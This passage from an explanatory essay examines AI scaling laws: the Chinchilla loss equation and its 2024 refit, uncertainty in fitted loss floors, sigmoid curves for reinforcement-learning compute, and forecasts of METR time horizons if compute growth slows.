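The unrounded 2022 values of α and β were 0.3392 and 0.2849, which give an exponent of about 0.155. Since 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor. Halving that error takes about 88 times the compute.

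The total loss falls much less. The equation gives a loss of 1.900 at 10^24 operations and 1.838 at 10^25, a drop of about 3%, because only 0.207 of the 1.900 is above the floor. The equation does not measure how much more a model can do when its loss falls by 3%.

### A floor that moved

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the 2022 results from the colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same equation. They estimated the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

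They had become suspicious partly because the 2022 paper gave a narrow confidence interval for one quantity derived from the exponents. An interval that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. One of the team's lead members later explained that the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best curve. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made its predictions worse.

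The table gives the lowest loss that each equation allows for a given amount of compute.

| Training compute (operations) | 2022 equation | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| 10^22 | 2.115 | 2.141 |
| 10^24 | 1.900 | 1.960 |
| 10^26 | 1.795 | 1.880 |
| 10^28 | 1.743 | 1.845 |
| Floor | 1.693 | 1.817 |

No model in the 2022 data can have used much more than 5 × 10^22 operations, so the two curves are close over the whole observed range. At about 3 × 10^25 operations, the 2022 curve drops below the refit's floor. For comparison, the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4.

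### Why data far above the floor say little about it

Poorly chosen software settings caused the 2022 error, but floors are hard to estimate even when the software works properly. Far above the floor, a lower floor with a smaller exponent produces almost the same curve as a higher floor with a larger exponent. The middle row of the next table shows the 2022 equation. The other two rows use floors of 1.55 and 1.80, with exponents chosen to keep their curves close to the 2022 curve between 10^19 and 10^22 operations.

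| Floor | Exponent | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.129 | 2.913 | 2.563 | 2.302 | 2.109 | 1.779 | 1.644 |
| 1.69 | 0.155 | 2.922 | 2.553 | 2.295 | 2.115 | 1.838 | 1.743 |
| 1.80 | 0.181 | 2.931 | 2.546 | 2.291 | 2.124 | 1.893 | 1.827 |

In the first four columns, the top and bottom rows are always within 0.01 of the middle one, which is about as precisely as Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the chart. But reaching a loss of 1.9 takes about 17 times as much compute on the bottom curve as on the top one, and the bottom curve never reaches 1.8.

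Fits to real data have the same problem. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits Hoffmann's equation to models of particle collisions, and floors anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 fit almost equally well. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the floor and the shape of the curve are not independent, so a fitted floor does not measure the true one.

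Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) write in *Ambiguous Fits* that Hoffmann's equation is probably still the most popular choice. Researchers usually fit it to the logarithms of the losses with a method that limits the influence of outliers. They run the fit from many starting guesses and keep the best result. Others fit loss directly as a function of compute. For example, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) takes the lowest loss at each level of compute and fits a floor plus a power of compute to those points.

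Mlodozeniec and Frei searched four published datasets for curves that fit at least as well as the standard procedure's, and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from imperfect searching, since the standard fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible by the fitting program's own measure. A better search would not remove all of it. In an artificial dataset, the estimates from two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

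*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out the floor to avoid this problem can make an exponent look less than half its true size. It also compared power laws with exponentials, both with a floor. For loss as a function of the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case. The evidence that loss approaches its floor along a power law is therefore much better than the evidence about where the floor is.

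Researchers also disagree about how the equation should combine model size and data. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing Hoffmann's two-variable equation with a small neural network, which fitted their losses better. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an equation that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. On one dataset, it cut the error of distant predictions from 9.8 to 1.6 when fitted to a limited selection of runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 when fitted to the full set.

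### A saturating curve for reinforcement learning

Developers now also spend a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how its gains depend on compute. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.) They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted this curve:

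R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the equation becomes

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)C/(C + M)

This is the saturating hyperbola of the *E. coli* papers, 1 + at/(t + b), with compute in place of generations. In most of the large runs, B was between 1.6 and 2.4. When B is above 1, the curve accelerates before it slows.

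Khatri and colleagues considered a power law too, but theirs also had a ceiling:

R = A − D/C^B

where D is another constant. At high compute the two equations are nearly identical. The choice between them therefore had no bearing on whether gains would level off, only on how well each curve could find the ceiling from early data. In their longest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate flattened near 0.65. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, and one fitted from 5,000 hours gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times.

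The power law probably gets the ceiling wrong because it can only slow down, while the fitted sigmoid, with B at 1.70 and M at 10,909 GPU-hours, accelerates until about 4,900 GPU-hours. The power law therefore cannot match the data before that point, and including those data in the fit distorts its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues could recover the right ceiling with a power law by fitting only the data from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, but the purpose is to predict a long run from a short one.

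They tested the sigmoid by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run and extending it to 100,000. The later pass rates followed the predicted curve closely. This was a held-out test, but an easy one, because the model had already made about 93% of its predicted total gain by 50,000 hours. The curve predicted less than 5% more by 100,000, or at most 0.03 in pass rate. A slow further improvement, like the possible second component in the bacterial data, would barely show over one doubling of compute. A second run, on a larger model, was a somewhat harder test because the team fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The predictions held there too.

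### One recipe's ceiling and the next recipe

The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. The ceiling moved when Khatri's team changed the training method. The table gives some of their estimates, which have a margin of error of about 0.02.

| Training run | Compute for half the gain (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
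| Larger batches of problems | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

In an earlier version of the recipe, calculating the model's final outputs with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted before that change could have predicted the rest of the run accurately and still underestimated what reinforcement learning could achieve with the same model.

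Recipes can also rank differently by ceiling than by early results. Larger batches and longer answers both slowed early training but raised the final level. A developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both. Fitted ceilings are most useful for choosing between recipes that already exist.

The ceilings of the fitted curves do not limit untried recipes. If each new recipe has a higher ceiling than the last, the best available result can keep rising even though every individual curve flattens, as in Ge's model of successive technologies. The pass rate cannot exceed 1, but that limit applies to a given set of problems, and a developer can write harder ones.

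### Progress per unit of compute and progress per year

Lenski's bacteria go through generations at a steady rate, so a curve that slows down over generations slows down in the same way over time. AI developers, however, use several times as much compute each year as the year before. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, plotting a curve against time instead of compute changes its shape.

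| Gains plotted against compute | The same gains plotted against time |
|---|---|
| Logarithm | Straight line |
| Rising power law | Exponential |
| Falling power law with a floor | Exponential approach to the floor |
| Saturating hyperbola | Logistic curve |

The first two rows show how progress can stay steady or accelerate despite diminishing returns to compute. Suppose that capability rises by 10 points whenever compute grows tenfold. The first 10 points might take a thousand GPU-hours, and the next 10 would take nine thousand more. But if compute grows tenfold every year, capability rises by 10 points a year.

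The last row also makes the reinforcement-learning curve a logistic curve in time. With a B of 1.70 and compute growing fivefold a year, a fixed training recipe would go from 10% to 90% of its total gain in about 19 months. A capability chart could then show a sharp rise and a plateau whose timing depended as much on the developer's budget as on the training method.

### If compute growth halves

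Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how METR's time horizon depends on compute. They assume that the horizon h depends on training compute C multiplied by software efficiency S, and that S improves through experiments, which use compute X:

h = F(SC)

dS/dt = kS^(1 − β)X^λ

Dividing the second equation by S gives a growth rate of kX^λ/S^β. That rate can stay constant only if S^β grows as fast as X^λ, which means that S grows λ/β times as fast as X. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, then

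growth rate of h = γ(1 + λ/β)g

Everything in front of g is constant, so if the exponential growth rate of compute halves, that of the time horizon halves too. Compute that used to grow fivefold a year would then grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year.

The table shows the calculations for this case. The first row uses the 2022 loss equation, and the other rows start from the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026.

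| | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Error above the floor removed each year | 22% | 12% |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Time to reach a 167-hour horizon | 9 months | 19 months |
| Time to reach a 2,000-hour horizon | 22 months | 45 months |

Progress continues in the slower case, and the returns to each extra unit of compute are the same in both columns. But a chart of capability against time would still bend, and someone who saw only that chart might conclude that AI methods were reaching their limits.

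Whitfill and colleagues checked their assumption about F using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but not in training methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, although it flattened slightly at the top. The flattening shrank when they adjusted for how well each model's developers had balanced size and data. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the evidence decisive.

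They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The model predicted a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and a seven-year delay at 80% reliability. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after compute growth slows.

These dates assume that the old ratio between compute growth and horizon growth still holds, but it seems to have changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points out that horizons had started to grow about tenfold a year, while compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Developers apparently got the extra progress from reinforcement learning, without increasing compute faster than before. Slower compute growth could still halve the growth rate of time horizons, but from a higher starting rate.

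The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing researchers' work, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute rather than labour limits experiments.

### How long compute can keep growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales if the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips and run each training job for longer, but they can't keep doing either indefinitely.

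Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027.

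Training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that developers will reach this length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but they would need data centers to house them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an ordinary data center takes one to two years to build and a very large one two to three years, so each increase in scale takes longer to prepare than the last.

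In its November dashboard, Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but in its May article it calls the scaling of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The article doesn't predict an abrupt stop, because even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and new chips would be better. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and projects that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If compute were growing fivefold a year before the slowdown, it would then grow about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year.

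### When reinforcement learning takes a large share

Progress could slow before growth in total compute does. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizons will return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending.

A small part of a budget can grow much faster than the whole. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as the model's initial training. They also report that reinforcement-learning compute increased more than tenfold between successive OpenAI models. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 4% of a developer's training compute and the total grows fivefold a year. Reinforcement-learning compute can then grow 25-fold a year for two years, as its share of the total rises from 4% to 20% to 100%. After that it can grow only fivefold a year.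 Because 25 is the square of 5, this halves its exponential growth rate. If horizons depended on reinforcement-learning compute through a power law, their doubling time would double.

Returns to reinforcement learning might also be poor to begin with. Toby Ord argues in *How well does RL scale* that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* summarises his argument, with the estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch replies that the data are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability is falling quickly.

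The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* predicted would be temporary. The forecast also covers 2027, so it could still come true.

The post's main alternative is that AI systems speed up research enough to offset any slowdown in compute. METR had estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns there. But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.
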